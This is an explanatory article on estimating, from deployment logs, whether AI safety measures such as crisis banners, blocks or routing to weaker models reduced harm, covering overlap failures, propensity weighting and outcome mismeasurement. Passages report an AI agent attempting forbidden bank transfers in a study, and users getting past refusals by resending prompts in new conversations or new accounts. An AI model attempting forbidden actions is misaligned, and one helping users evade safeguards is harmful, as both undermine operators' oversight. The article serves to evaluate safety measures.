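# Estimating whether a safety measure reduced harm from deployment logs with little overlap

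## Why deployment logs lack a fair comparison

Companies that run AI chatbots and similar systems add safety measures, such as showing a banner with helpline numbers, blocking a reply, or handing a risky request to a weaker model. To find out whether a measure reduced harm, an operator usually starts with deployment logs, which are records of the conversations that pass through the system. The operator must then estimate how much harm would have occurred without the measure, which is a causal question. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that handles such questions, can often answer them from non-experimental records by comparing treated cases with similar untreated ones. Deployment logs are poorly suited to this approach because operators apply a measure to the traffic that looks dangerous and leave the rest alone, so few untreated conversations, and sometimes none, resemble the treated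 ones.

### What a log row holds

One row stands for one conversation. It holds the text and a set of covariates, written X: facts the operator recorded before the measure could act, such as the date, the country, the type of account and the risk score. The risk score comes from a classifier, a small model that reads the conversation and rates how dangerous it looks. The row also holds the treatment, A, which is 1 if the conversation received the measure and 0 if it did not, and the outcome, Y, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 otherwise. (Finding out whether harm followed is often the hardest part in practice.)

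Suppose a user in distress saw a helpline banner and came to no harm. Perhaps the banner helped, or perhaps the user would have been fine without it. Statisticians describe this problem by giving each conversation two potential outcomes: Y(1), the harm that would follow with the measure, and Y(0), the harm that would follow without it. Only one of them happens, and better logging cannot recover the other. Researchers therefore cannot observe the effect on a single conversation, Y(1) minus Y(0), so they estimate the average effect over many conversations.

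The average effect is the mean of Y(1) minus Y(0) over all traffic, so it compares treating every conversation with treating none. The effect on the treated is the same mean over only the traffic that received the measure. An operator asking whether its measure helped mostly needs the effect on the treated, because multiplying it by the number of treated conversations and reversing the sign gives the number of harms prevented. The average effect also includes conversations that few operators would consider treating, such as a recipe request when the measure is a crisis banner.

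### An invented example

In this invented example, an operator logs 1,000,000 conversations and sorts them by risk score into three bands. Its trigger rule determines which conversations receive the safety measure. None in the low band receive it, half in the middle band do, as if chosen at random, and all in the high band do.

| Risk band | Conversations | Treated | Harms among treated | Untreated | Harms among untreated |
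|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900,000 | 0 | none to count | 900,000 | 90 (0.01%) |
| Middle | 60,000 | 30,000 | 90 (0.30%) | 30,000 | 150 (0.50%) |
| High | 40,000 | 40,000 | 800 (2.00%) | 0 | none to count |
| All | 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 890 (1.27%) | 930,000 | 240 (0.026%) |

In the middle band, the only one with both treated and untreated conversations, harm was less common with the measure, with 90 cases against 150 in groups of equal size. The naive comparison uses only the bottom row, where harm followed 1.27% of treated conversations, about 49 times the 0.026% rate for untreated ones. A manager who saw only that row would conclude that the measure causes harm and switch it off.

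The two totals disagree with the middle band because they describe different traffic. High-risk conversations make up 57% of the treated group and none of the untreated group, while low-risk conversations make up 97% of the untreated group. A little algebra separates the measure's effect from this difference in make-up. Write E for an average and a vertical bar for "among". Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | A=1], the harm rate the treated traffic would have had without the measure, gives:

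E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = effect on the treated + ( E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] )

The bracketed term is the bias, which measures how much more dangerous the treated traffic was to begin with. If 3% of the high-risk conversations would have ended in harm without the measure, the treated traffic would have produced 1,200 harms in the high band and about 150 in the middle band, or 1,350 in all (1.93%). The measure would then have prevented 460 of them, about a third, for an effect on the treated of −0.66 percentage points. But the bias would be +1.90 points, so the naive comparison would still come out at +1.25 points, and the measure would appear to have increased harm.

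### Confounding by indication

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A doctor's reason for giving a treatment is called its indication. Doctors give blood-pressure drugs mainly to the patients they think are most likely to have a stroke, so those patients may well have more strokes than people who never needed the drugs, even when the drugs work. *Confounding by indication*, an entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in health research, defines the term as a distortion that arises when the indication is the true cause of the outcome. The entry cites a review by Remschmidt and colleagues, who found some form of this confounding in 17 of 23 observational studies of influenza vaccine. In the studies that reported deaths from all causes, adjusting for confounders raised the vaccine's estimated benefit by 12%.

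Epidemiologists have called the bias intractable. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of reporting guidelines for drug research, gives the reason: the choice of treatment depends on the risk of the outcome that a doctor expects for an individual patient, and no database records that expectation.

If the trigger rule uses only the risk score, an AI system's deployment log contains the entire indication as a number. Clinic records lack the indication, but they allow comparisons because doctors differ, and two similar patients may leave two clinics with different prescriptions. A fixed threshold gives every conversation with the same score the same treatment, so the log has no treated and untreated conversations with equal scores to compare.

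### What a comparison has to assume

An effect is identified if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. Identifying the average effect usually relies on three assumptions. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, an introduction for health researchers, statistical tests typically cannot settle whether such assumptions hold, so researchers have to justify them from theory and from knowledge of how the data arose.

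Consistency means that the outcome in the log equals the potential outcome under the treatment the conversation received, so Y = Y(1) if treated and Y = Y(0) if not. This requires a well-defined treatment. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide to pitfalls in the field, points out that consistency rules out several "versions" of an exposure with different effects. Safety measures often come in versions. The crisis banner on Anthropic's chatbot site Claude.ai, for example, leads users to different helplines in different countries. One conversation's treatment must also not affect the outcomes of others. This can fail when the system blocks a request and the user rewords it in a new conversation that scores below the threshold, because the log then records any harm under an untreated conversation.

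No hidden confounding means that, among conversations with the same recorded covariates, whether the measure was applied is unrelated to the potential outcomes. This assumption fails if, for example, a human reviewer senses something in the text that no covariate captures and applies the measure by hand because of it.

Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, means that every kind of conversation has some chance of receiving the measure and some chance of not receiving it. In symbols, 0 < e(X) < 1, where the propensity score e(X) is the probability that a conversation with covariates X receives the measure.

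Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out where each assumption enters. For the harm rate without the measure, the argument runs:

E[Y(0)] = Σ P(X=x) · E[Y(0) | X=x]

= Σ P(X=x) · E[Y(0) | A=0, X=x]

= Σ P(X=x) · E[Y | A=0, X=x]

The first line splits the traffic into kinds x and weights each by its share. The middle line replaces all conversations of a kind with the untreated ones. This step assumes no hidden confounding, and it requires overlap because each kind must include some untreated conversations. The last line uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the logged outcome. With the invented numbers, the sum is 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.06 × 0.50% + 0.04 × an unknown rate. The unknown rate is the harm rate among untreated high-risk conversations, which the logs don't contain.

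The assumption of no hidden confounding holds automatically in the high and low bands, because everyone in a band receives the same treatment and no hidden trait can be related to who receives it. An operator can truthfully report that its rule depends only on a recorded score and still be unable to identify the effect.

Researchers often don't mention overlap. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of published studies, found that 68% did not mention the overlap assumption, while 32% did not mention the assumption of no hidden confounding. Only seven studies (9%) mentioned or checked all three assumptions.

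### Structural and practical failure

Overlap can fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) define a structural failure as a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1 for some part of the population. The average effect is then not identified, because the formula above has an undefined term. In a practical failure, the score lies strictly between 0 and 1 but so close to one of them that a sample contains few comparisons or none. The effect is still identified, but its estimates typically have a very large variance. A practical failure may not show up as a wide margin of error, however, because sparse data can increase bias with or without increasing variance, as Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) warn in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*.

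Medicine has examples of both kinds of failure. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. A larger registry would only add more untreated late arrivals. If a hospital happens to have seen three eligible patients of a certain age and all of them got the drug, the failure is practical, and more patients would probably fix it.

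The two can look identical in a table, and only knowledge from outside the table can distinguish them. Zivich and colleagues present a small data set in which one group contains 15 people, all treated. In one imagined population, people of that kind could never go untreated. In another, each had a 1% chance of going untreated, and the researchers attribute the empty cell to bad luck, although all 15 would be treated 86% of the time.

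The operator of an AI system generally knows whether a lack of overlap is structural, because it wrote the trigger rule, though some cases are unclear. For example, doctors occasionally prescribe penicillin by mistake to people who are allergic to it. The probability of treatment is therefore above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still regard the lack of overlap as structural. A classifier outage that lets a few dangerous conversations through untreated would be a similar case. Whether those conversations are useful depends on what else went wrong that day.

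### How trigger rules remove the comparison

The most common rule for applying a safety measure is a threshold on a risk score. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier that flags conversations with possible suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and a flag makes a crisis banner appear. If the flag alone determines whether the banner appears, flagged conversations have a propensity score of 1 and all others have a score of 0. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, classifiers sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. Such false alarms add harmless conversations to the treated group, but they don't add flagged conversations to the untreated group.

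Thresholds also change over time. After the launch, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer benign requests. Logs pooled from before and after the retraining will therefore contain similar requests that were treated differently, which an analyst may take for overlap. This is overlap only if the date does not affect the outcome. If the analyst includes the classifier's version as a covariate, the overlap disappears.

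Other measures apply to all users at once. Anthropic puts its instructions on sensitive conversations in a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, and OpenAI blocks self-harm images for all ChatGPT users. While such a measure is on, there is no untreated traffic, so the only possible comparison is with an earlier period, when other things were different too.

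A study of two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod, gives some idea of how much this problem can distort estimates. Natalizumab came first, so its early patients could not have received fingolimod. The main analysis excluded these patients, and the analysts tested the effect of including patients regardless of when they started treatment. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* reports that this substantially inflated the estimated difference in relapses when the analysts matched similar patients. When they reweighted the patients instead, the relapse estimate barely changed, but the estimated difference in worsening disability shrank. The error depended on the method, and without the main analysis for comparison, the analysts could not have known which estimate was wrong.

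Some safety measures apply to a group of users instead of to conversations that cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system, introduced in January 2026, that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. Since August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users whom the system estimates to be under 18, or who give their age as 13 to 17, automatically get a version with stronger protections. Minors whom the system classifies as adults don't get this version, but they may not be a fair comparison group, because they write like adults or use the service as adults do, and either trait could affect their risk.

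The same difficulty arises when an operator exempts a group. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic gave a small number of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The Mythos 5 logs presumably contain alarming security questions to which those safeguards were not applied. But these questions come from selected professionals, and an analyst who ignores who asked in order to gain overlap can no longer assume that there is no hidden confounding.

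Opt-in measures differ because the user makes the choice. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect cause for concern. Minors cannot enrol, which is a structural failure of overlap, and if few adults enrol, there will be practical failures among adults too. Otherwise overlap may hold, because two adults with the same recorded covariates can easily choose differently. The comparison is still weak because adults who enrol have someone they can name, and may be safer for that reason alone. The corresponding error in vaccine research is called "healthy vaccinee bias". It makes the treatment look better than it is, whereas assigning treatment by a risk threshold usually makes it look worse.

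### The missing number

In the invented example, the logs lack two harm rates needed to estimate the average effect. They don't show how often low-risk conversations would lead to harm with the measure, or how often high-risk conversations would lead to harm without it. Of these, the effect on the treated requires only the second, because no low-risk conversation received the measure. Zivich and colleagues list the effect on the treated among the quantities that, in general, need a weaker form of overlap. It requires untreated counterparts only for the treated conversations.

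Call the missing rate q. The treated traffic produced 890 harms. Without the measure it would have produced about 150 in the middle band, going by the untreated half, and 40,000 × q in the high band. So:

effect on the treated = (890 − 150 − 40,000q) / 70,000 = (740 − 40,000q) / 70,000

Without a further assumption, the million logged rows fit all of the following values of q equally well. If q is 3%, the measure prevented 460 harms. If q is 2%, it did nothing in the high band and prevented 60 harms in the middle one. At 1.85%, the effect on the treated is zero. At 1.5%, the measure caused 140 more harms than it prevented, as a clumsy intervention in a crisis conceivably could.

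## What the logs record as harm

The invented example has a column for harms, but operators rarely know which conversations led to harm. Before estimating anything, an operator has to decide what the outcome Y stands for and find out how its logs record it, because a sound estimate of the effect on the wrong outcome can mislead as badly as the naive comparison.

### From a bad reply to an injury

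Harm can mean that the model's reply broke a policy, that the user acted on the reply, or that someone got hurt. Logs usually show only whether the reply broke a policy. People can read only a small sample of the traffic, so a classifier or a language model does most of the scoring.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT after OpenAI trained it to take more account of context and added "safety summaries", short notes on worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. The tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant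 improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Constructed conversations avoid the overlap problem, because a company can run the same ones with and without a measure. But they have no real user who could act on a reply, so OpenAI's results cannot show how many people the updates kept from harm. (The figures from production traffic that OpenAI published in October 2025 also rate replies.)

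Real conversations occasionally contain signs that a user acted on a model's response. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. They rated a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs or actions separately from evidence that it had done so, such as a user's regret at having sent a message the model drafted. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and evidence of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the last two figures are probably lower bounds, because a user who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

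Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether they followed an AI's advice, a follow-up that logs don't contain. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

Injuries and deaths rarely appear in logs. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI discovered the second account only after police named the shooter.

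Injuries need not fall in proportion to bad replies, which may be all an operator can count. Suppose that 1,000 replies break a policy. Curious users asked for 900 of them, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to an injury, and determined users asked for the other 100, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of injuries is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9. A measure that stops 500 of the replies to curious users halves the violations but prevents only 0.5 expected injuries, about 8% of the total.

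### When the measure blocks the reply

If the measure is a hard block, the user never sees the reply, so the reply cannot directly cause harm. Y(1) is then close to 0 for every treated conversation. (It may not be exactly 0, since a refusal could upset someone in a crisis.) The effect on the treated becomes:

effect on the treated ≈ 0 − E[Y(0) | A=1]

A block prevents as much harm as the blocked traffic would have caused. The measure in the invented example must be milder than a block, because 890 harms followed treated conversations. With a block, that count would have been close to 0, and the number of harms prevented would have been 150 + 40,000q, where q is still the missing harm rate in the high band. That comes to 1,350 if q is 3% and 750 if q is 1.5%. The milder measure increased harm overall if q was 1.5%. We would know that a block reduced harm, but the size of the reduction would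 still depend on q.

Blocking also prevents the operator from learning q. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can see how that person would have behaved if released, which is what courts want a risk-assessment tool to predict.

Having people review the blocked conversations can't determine q, because reviewers judge content and q depends on what users would have done with it. If reviewers read the 40,000 high-risk conversations and judged half of them dangerous, the operator could accurately report that it had stopped 20,000 dangerous conversations. But if q is 3%, the 40,000 conversations would have led to 1,200 harms, about one for every 17 conversations marked dangerous. If q is 1.5%, they would have led to 600. The reviewers would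 see the same text and reach the same verdicts in either case.

Reviewers could instead estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach to predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. For uncertain cases, it uses experts' imperfect guesses about the unobserved outcome. A reviewer reading a chat log probably has less basis for such a guess than a doctor who has watched many similar patients.

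Blocked attempts are a poor count of harm prevented, even when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) attempts the harmful act itself. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave agents a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the software blocked forbidden transfers and the other allowed them. On tasks that required some arithmetic, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software blocked them, but completed one in only 41% of cases when it did not. Counting blocked attempts would therefore have doubled the apparent benefit of the block. Yu and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that a count of completed violations hides how often an agent tries. The number of attempts matters for judging the model, but the benefit of the block depends on how many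 violations are completed without it.

A block also has to come before the user sees anything, or Y(1) can be almost as high as Y(0). *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts that disappeared from the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The researchers inferred that Facebook had removed most of them. They used the average growth curve of surviving posts from the same page to estimate how many likes, comments and shares each missing post would otherwise have gained.

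In the weeks before the 6 January riot, the median removed post had been up for 21 hours, and removals prevented only 21.2% of the predicted engagement. Around the day of the riot, they prevented 25.8%. From 12 January Facebook began removing many older posts, and removing those that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented 0.60% of their predicted engagement. A count of removals would have risen that week, even though these late removals prevented almost no engagement.

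The researchers tested their method by pretending to delete 10,000 surviving posts, and their predictions of total engagement came within 5% of the actual figure. This is reassuring for surviving posts, but Facebook presumably removed the others because they differed in some way. We can't check whether the removed posts would have followed the same curve, because Y(0), their engagement had they stayed up, is missing. Engagement is also only a measure of exposure, and is weak evidence of whether anyone acted on a post.

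### Errors in the outcome measure

Some operators may use one classifier both to trigger the measure and to score the outcome. Suppose the measure withholds every reply the classifier flags, and the classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 replies that break the policy, along with 400 harmless ones. If the operator runs the same classifier over the replies users received, it will find no violations, because the measure withheld every reply it would flag. The operator would report a fall from 1,200 violations to 0, when the true fall was from 1,000 to 200.

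*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest separates sampling from labeling. Items with higher risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models are more likely to enter a daily sample, and analysts reweight the sample to correct for this. A language model then labels the items according to a written policy, without using the risk scores.

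A separate labeller still makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, false positives can swamp the real cases. If r is the share of true violations that the labeller catches, f the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and θ the true rate, then:

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the same relation to language models used as judges. Dobi and colleagues point out that if the true violation rate θ and the false positive rate f are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false.

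Suppose the labeller in the invented example has r = 90% and f = 1%. In the low band, it would find 81 of the 90 real harms and add about 9,000 false ones. In the middle band, it would count about 380 harms in the treated half and 434 in the untreated half, so the measure would seem to cut harm by 12% when it actually cut it by 40%. The absolute difference would shrink only from 60 harms to a little over 50, because the false positives are nearly equal in the two halves and mostly cancel.

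An operator can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This requires an accurate value of f. If the operator believed f was 1.1% instead of 1%, it would estimate a reduction of 52% instead of 40%. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating r and f on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because error rates on a convenient test set may differ.

The labeller's errors also stop cancelling out if the measure changes how often they occur. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording biased language models acting as safety judges by up to 15%. A measure that passes risky requests to a more apologetic model could therefore reduce recorded harm without reducing actual harm. If f were 0.8% in the treated half of the middle band and 1% in the untreated half, the labeller would record about 60 fewer false harms among treated conversations,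 as many as the real harms the measure prevented.

A measure can also change what users write afterwards, and so what the logs can record. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. If an operator learns of harm from what users write later, refusals will reduce the recorded harm even when they prevent no harm.

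Suppose the measure had no effect in the middle band, and the treated and untreated halves each had 150 harms. If 60% of the affected users wrote again after an ordinary reply and 50% did so after the measure, the operator would learn of 90 harms in the untreated half and 75 in the treated half, an apparent reduction of 17%. A measure that invites users to report problems would instead increase the number of known harms and so look harmful. More generally, Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and that some users do not report content they went looking for.

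### Spillover and displacement

Users who retry after a refusal break the assumption that one conversation's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and chat logs give some idea of how often they retry. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced how people revised story-writing prompts in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. Among users who resent prompts both in the same conversation and in a new one, resending got past the refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one.

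Kireyev found a similar pattern in a set of risky GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, where 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Analysts often allow for repeat users by grouping each user's conversations when they calculate margins of error. Kireyev points out that this corrects the margin of error but does not stop one conversation from affecting another.

The comparison counts each harm displaced in this way twice in the measure's favour, because the harm is missing from the treated half and added to the untreated half. In the middle band, the treated half had 90 harms and the untreated half had 150, so the comparison gives an estimate of 60 harms prevented. Suppose that 20 of the 150 came from users whom the measure had turned away and who got what they wanted in a second conversation. Without the measure, each half would have had 130 harms, or 260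 in total. The actual total was 240, so the measure prevented 20.

The remedy is to compare users or accounts instead of conversations, so that a harm after a second attempt counts against the measure that prompted that attempt. This requires recognising the same person across conversations. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the scrambled IP addresses in WildChat did not reliably identify individuals, so they linked users by the similarity of their prompts. Operators can use logins, but a banned user can open another account. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that the company had banned an account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, after automated flagging and human review. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. If a user moves to another company's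 model, the first operator has no record of what follows.

Switching from conversations to accounts can also make overlap worse. In the invented example, 7% of conversations received the measure. If those conversations were spread at random across users, someone with 50 conversations would have a 97% chance of receiving it at least once. Risky conversations probably cluster among fewer people, which would leave more of the heavy users untreated, but they would be the users whose conversations never looked dangerous.

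## Propensity scores and how they fail near zero and one

Once an operator has an outcome it can count, it needs untreated conversations that resemble the treated ones. Few pairs of conversations will match on date, country, account type and risk score all at once. The usual remedy is to compare conversations with the same propensity score, e(X), which is the probability of treatment given the recorded covariates X.

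Medical researchers have to estimate the propensity score, usually with logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no event. But an operator can often get the score directly from the trigger rule. In the invented example, the score is 0 in the low band, 0.5 in the middle band and 1 in the high band.

### Why one number is enough

In 1983, Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that among conversations with the same propensity score, the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of covariates on average. Suppose 1,000 conversations from new accounts and 3,000 from old accounts all have a 30% chance of treatment. About 300 conversations from new accounts and 900 from old accounts will receive the measure, and about 700 and 2,100 will not. Both groups have about three conversations from old accounts for every one from a new account, so account age cannot explain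 a difference in harm between them.

Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that if there is no hidden confounding given all the covariates, there is none given the propensity score alone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by Peng Ding, gives a short proof:

P(A=1 | Y(0), Y(1), e(X)) = E[ P(A=1 | Y(0), Y(1), X) | Y(0), Y(1), e(X) ]

= E[ e(X) | Y(0), Y(1), e(X) ]

= e(X)

The first line averages over all the kinds of conversation that share a score. The second drops the potential outcomes from the inner probability, which we can do because we assume there is no hidden confounding. The third holds because e(X) is already fixed. So treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among conversations with the same score.

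This makes the comparison simpler, but it does not supply untreated conversations where the trigger rule left none.

### Matching and weighting

The simplest method sorts conversations into groups by propensity score and compares treated with untreated conversations within each group. Rosenbaum and Rubin suggested five groups. A fixed number of groups leaves some bias even in very large datasets, because conversations within a group still differ. With too many groups, some may contain only one treated or one untreated member, which is too few to calculate a standard error. In the textbook's example, which estimates the effect of school meals on body-mass index, this happened with 80 groups but not with 50.

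Matching pairs each treated conversation with the untreated one whose score is closest, then averages the differences:

effect on the treated ≈ average over treated conversations of (own outcome − match's outcome)

In the middle band, this gives 90 harms with the measure and an estimated 150 without it. The high band has no untreated conversations, so a program that always uses the nearest match would use one from the middle band, where harm followed 0.5% of untreated conversations. It would estimate 200 harms in the high band without the measure, for a total of 350 across the two bands. The total with the measure was 890, so the measure would appear to have caused 540 harms.

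Inverse probability weighting keeps every conversation and counts some of them more heavily:

E[Y(1)] = E[ A × Y / e(X) ]

E[Y(0)] = E[ (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(X)) ]

If the rule leaves one in four conversations of some kind untreated, each untreated one gets a weight of four. In the middle band, where the rule treats half the conversations, every conversation gets a weight of two. The weighted count of harms is then 300 for the 150 untreated harms and 180 for the 90 treated harms, so treating the whole band would prevent 120 harms compared with treating none of it.

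Estimating the effect on the treated requires different weights. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues, 2026) gives each treated case a weight of 1 and each untreated case a weight of e/(1 − e). The untreated weight is 0 in the low band, which therefore drops out, and 1 in the middle band. In the high band the formula gives 1/0, so the weight is undefined.

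In a real sample the weights rarely add up to exactly the number of conversations, so analysts usually divide by their sum. In the school-meals example, this step changed the estimated effect on body-mass index from −1.52 to −0.16.

### Adding an outcome model

An analyst can instead model the outcome. Write m(X) for the harm rate that conversations of kind X would have without the measure, and put a hat on anything estimated. The analyst fits m̂ to the untreated conversations and uses it to predict harm for all of them. The doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with weighting:

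E[Y(0)] ≈ average of { m̂(X) + (1 − A) × (Y − m̂(X)) / (1 − ê(X)) }

The first term is the prediction. The second takes the prediction errors among untreated conversations and weights them up to correct the average. An accurate outcome model leaves errors that average to zero, so a wrong propensity score does no damage. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted errors cancel whatever bias the outcome model has. The proof shows that the remaining bias is a product:

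bias = E[ (e(X) − ê(X)) / (1 − ê(X)) × (m̂(X) − m(X)) ]

The estimator's bias is zero if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. But dividing by 1 − ê(X) magnifies errors wherever nearly everyone receives the treatment.

### When 40 conversations stand for 40,000

Suppose the classifier times out at random on one conversation in 1,000, so that 40 of the 40,000 high-band conversations go untreated. The propensity score in that band is then 0.999 instead of 1. The missing harm rate q is now identified, and each of the 40 conversations gets a weight of 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000.

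If q were 5%, the chance of seeing no harm among the 40 would be 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. If that happened, the operator would estimate that the high band would have had no harm without the measure, even though about 800 harms occurred with it. The usual formula would also give a standard error of zero for this band's untreated harm rate, because all 40 outcomes would be identical.

If q is 3%, the measure prevents about 400 harms in the high band, but the operator has no chance of estimating 400. Each harm among the 40 counts as 1,000, so the estimate moves in steps of 1,000:

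| Harms among the 40 | Chance if q is 3% | What the operator would conclude about the high band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | The measure caused about 800 harms |
| 1 | 37% | It prevented about 200 |
| 2 | 22% | It prevented about 1,200 |
| 3 or more | 12% | It prevented 2,200 or more |

A general formula shows where this instability comes from. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, gives the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator of the average effect can reach in a large sample of n cases:

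variance = (1/n) × { E[ σ₁²(X)/e(X) + σ₀²(X)/(1 − e(X)) ] + variance of the effect across kinds X }

Here σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome with and without the measure among conversations of the same kind. For a harm rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Kinds of conversation that rarely receive the measure inflate the 1/e term, and kinds that almost always receive it inflate the 1/(1 − e) term.

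The low band still has no treated conversations, so the formula can only cover the other two bands. If q is 3%, the average effect over the 100,000 conversations in those two bands is −0.52 percentage points, and the standard error is 1.08 points, about twice the size of the effect. The 40 escaped conversations account for more than 99% of the variance. If the rule had treated only half the high band, the standard error would have been 0.07 points.

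An operator can spot this problem before looking at any outcomes by calculating an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The two bands contain 30,000 untreated conversations with a weight of 2 and 40 with a weight of 1,000. The formula gives 100,000² / 40,120,000, so these 30,040 conversations are worth about 249 equally weighted ones. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas, 2020) uses a closely related formula, which it credits to Kish, to approximate how much weighting inflates the variance.

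### Identified but slow to estimate

The margin of error of an average normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size. That still holds in the example, where the highest propensity score is 0.999, so having 160 escaped conversations instead of 40 would halve the margin.

Some trigger rules might instead raise the chance of treatment smoothly towards 1 as the risk score rises. The average effect is still identified if the chance never reaches 1. But as the log grows, it will contain untreated conversations with increasingly large weights, which can slow the estimate's convergence to the true effect. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) distinguishes "strict overlap", in which the propensity score stays a fixed distance from 0 and 1, from "limited overlap", in which it can come arbitrarily close.

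An estimator can keep the square-root rate despite limited overlap if little enough of the traffic has propensity scores near zero or one. In an example of Karim's, the propensity score e is √X/2, with X spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score can be arbitrarily close to 0, but the average of 1/e is only 4, so the variance stays finite. If e itself were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/e would be infinite.

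Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, puts the dividing line at roughly this even spread. If more traffic than that lies near the edge, the smallest achievable variance is infinite, and Khan and Tamer (2010) showed that no estimator can then guarantee the square-root rate. The error of Dorn's estimator may shrink as slowly as the fourth root of the sample size grows, in which case halving the margin of error takes 16 times as much data.

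The margin of error also becomes less trustworthy. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) showed that when some probabilities are close to zero, the errors of a weighted estimate may not follow the bell curve that the usual 95% interval assumes, even in large samples.

### What truncating the weights does

Analysts often limit extreme weights by truncating the propensity score. Karim keeps it between 0.025 and 0.975, so no weight can exceed 40. (Trimming, which drops the extreme cases altogether, changes whose effect the analyst is estimating.)

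In the example, this cap cuts the weight of each of the 40 escaped conversations from 1,000 to 40, and the effective sample size rises from 249 to about 20,600. But those conversations now represent 1,600 conversations instead of 40,000. If q is 3%, the harm rate without the measure over the two bands is 1.5%, but the truncated estimate would average about 0.56%. The estimated rate with the measure would stay close to 1%. The operator would therefore estimate that the measure increased harm by about 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.09, when it actually reduced harm by 0.52 points.

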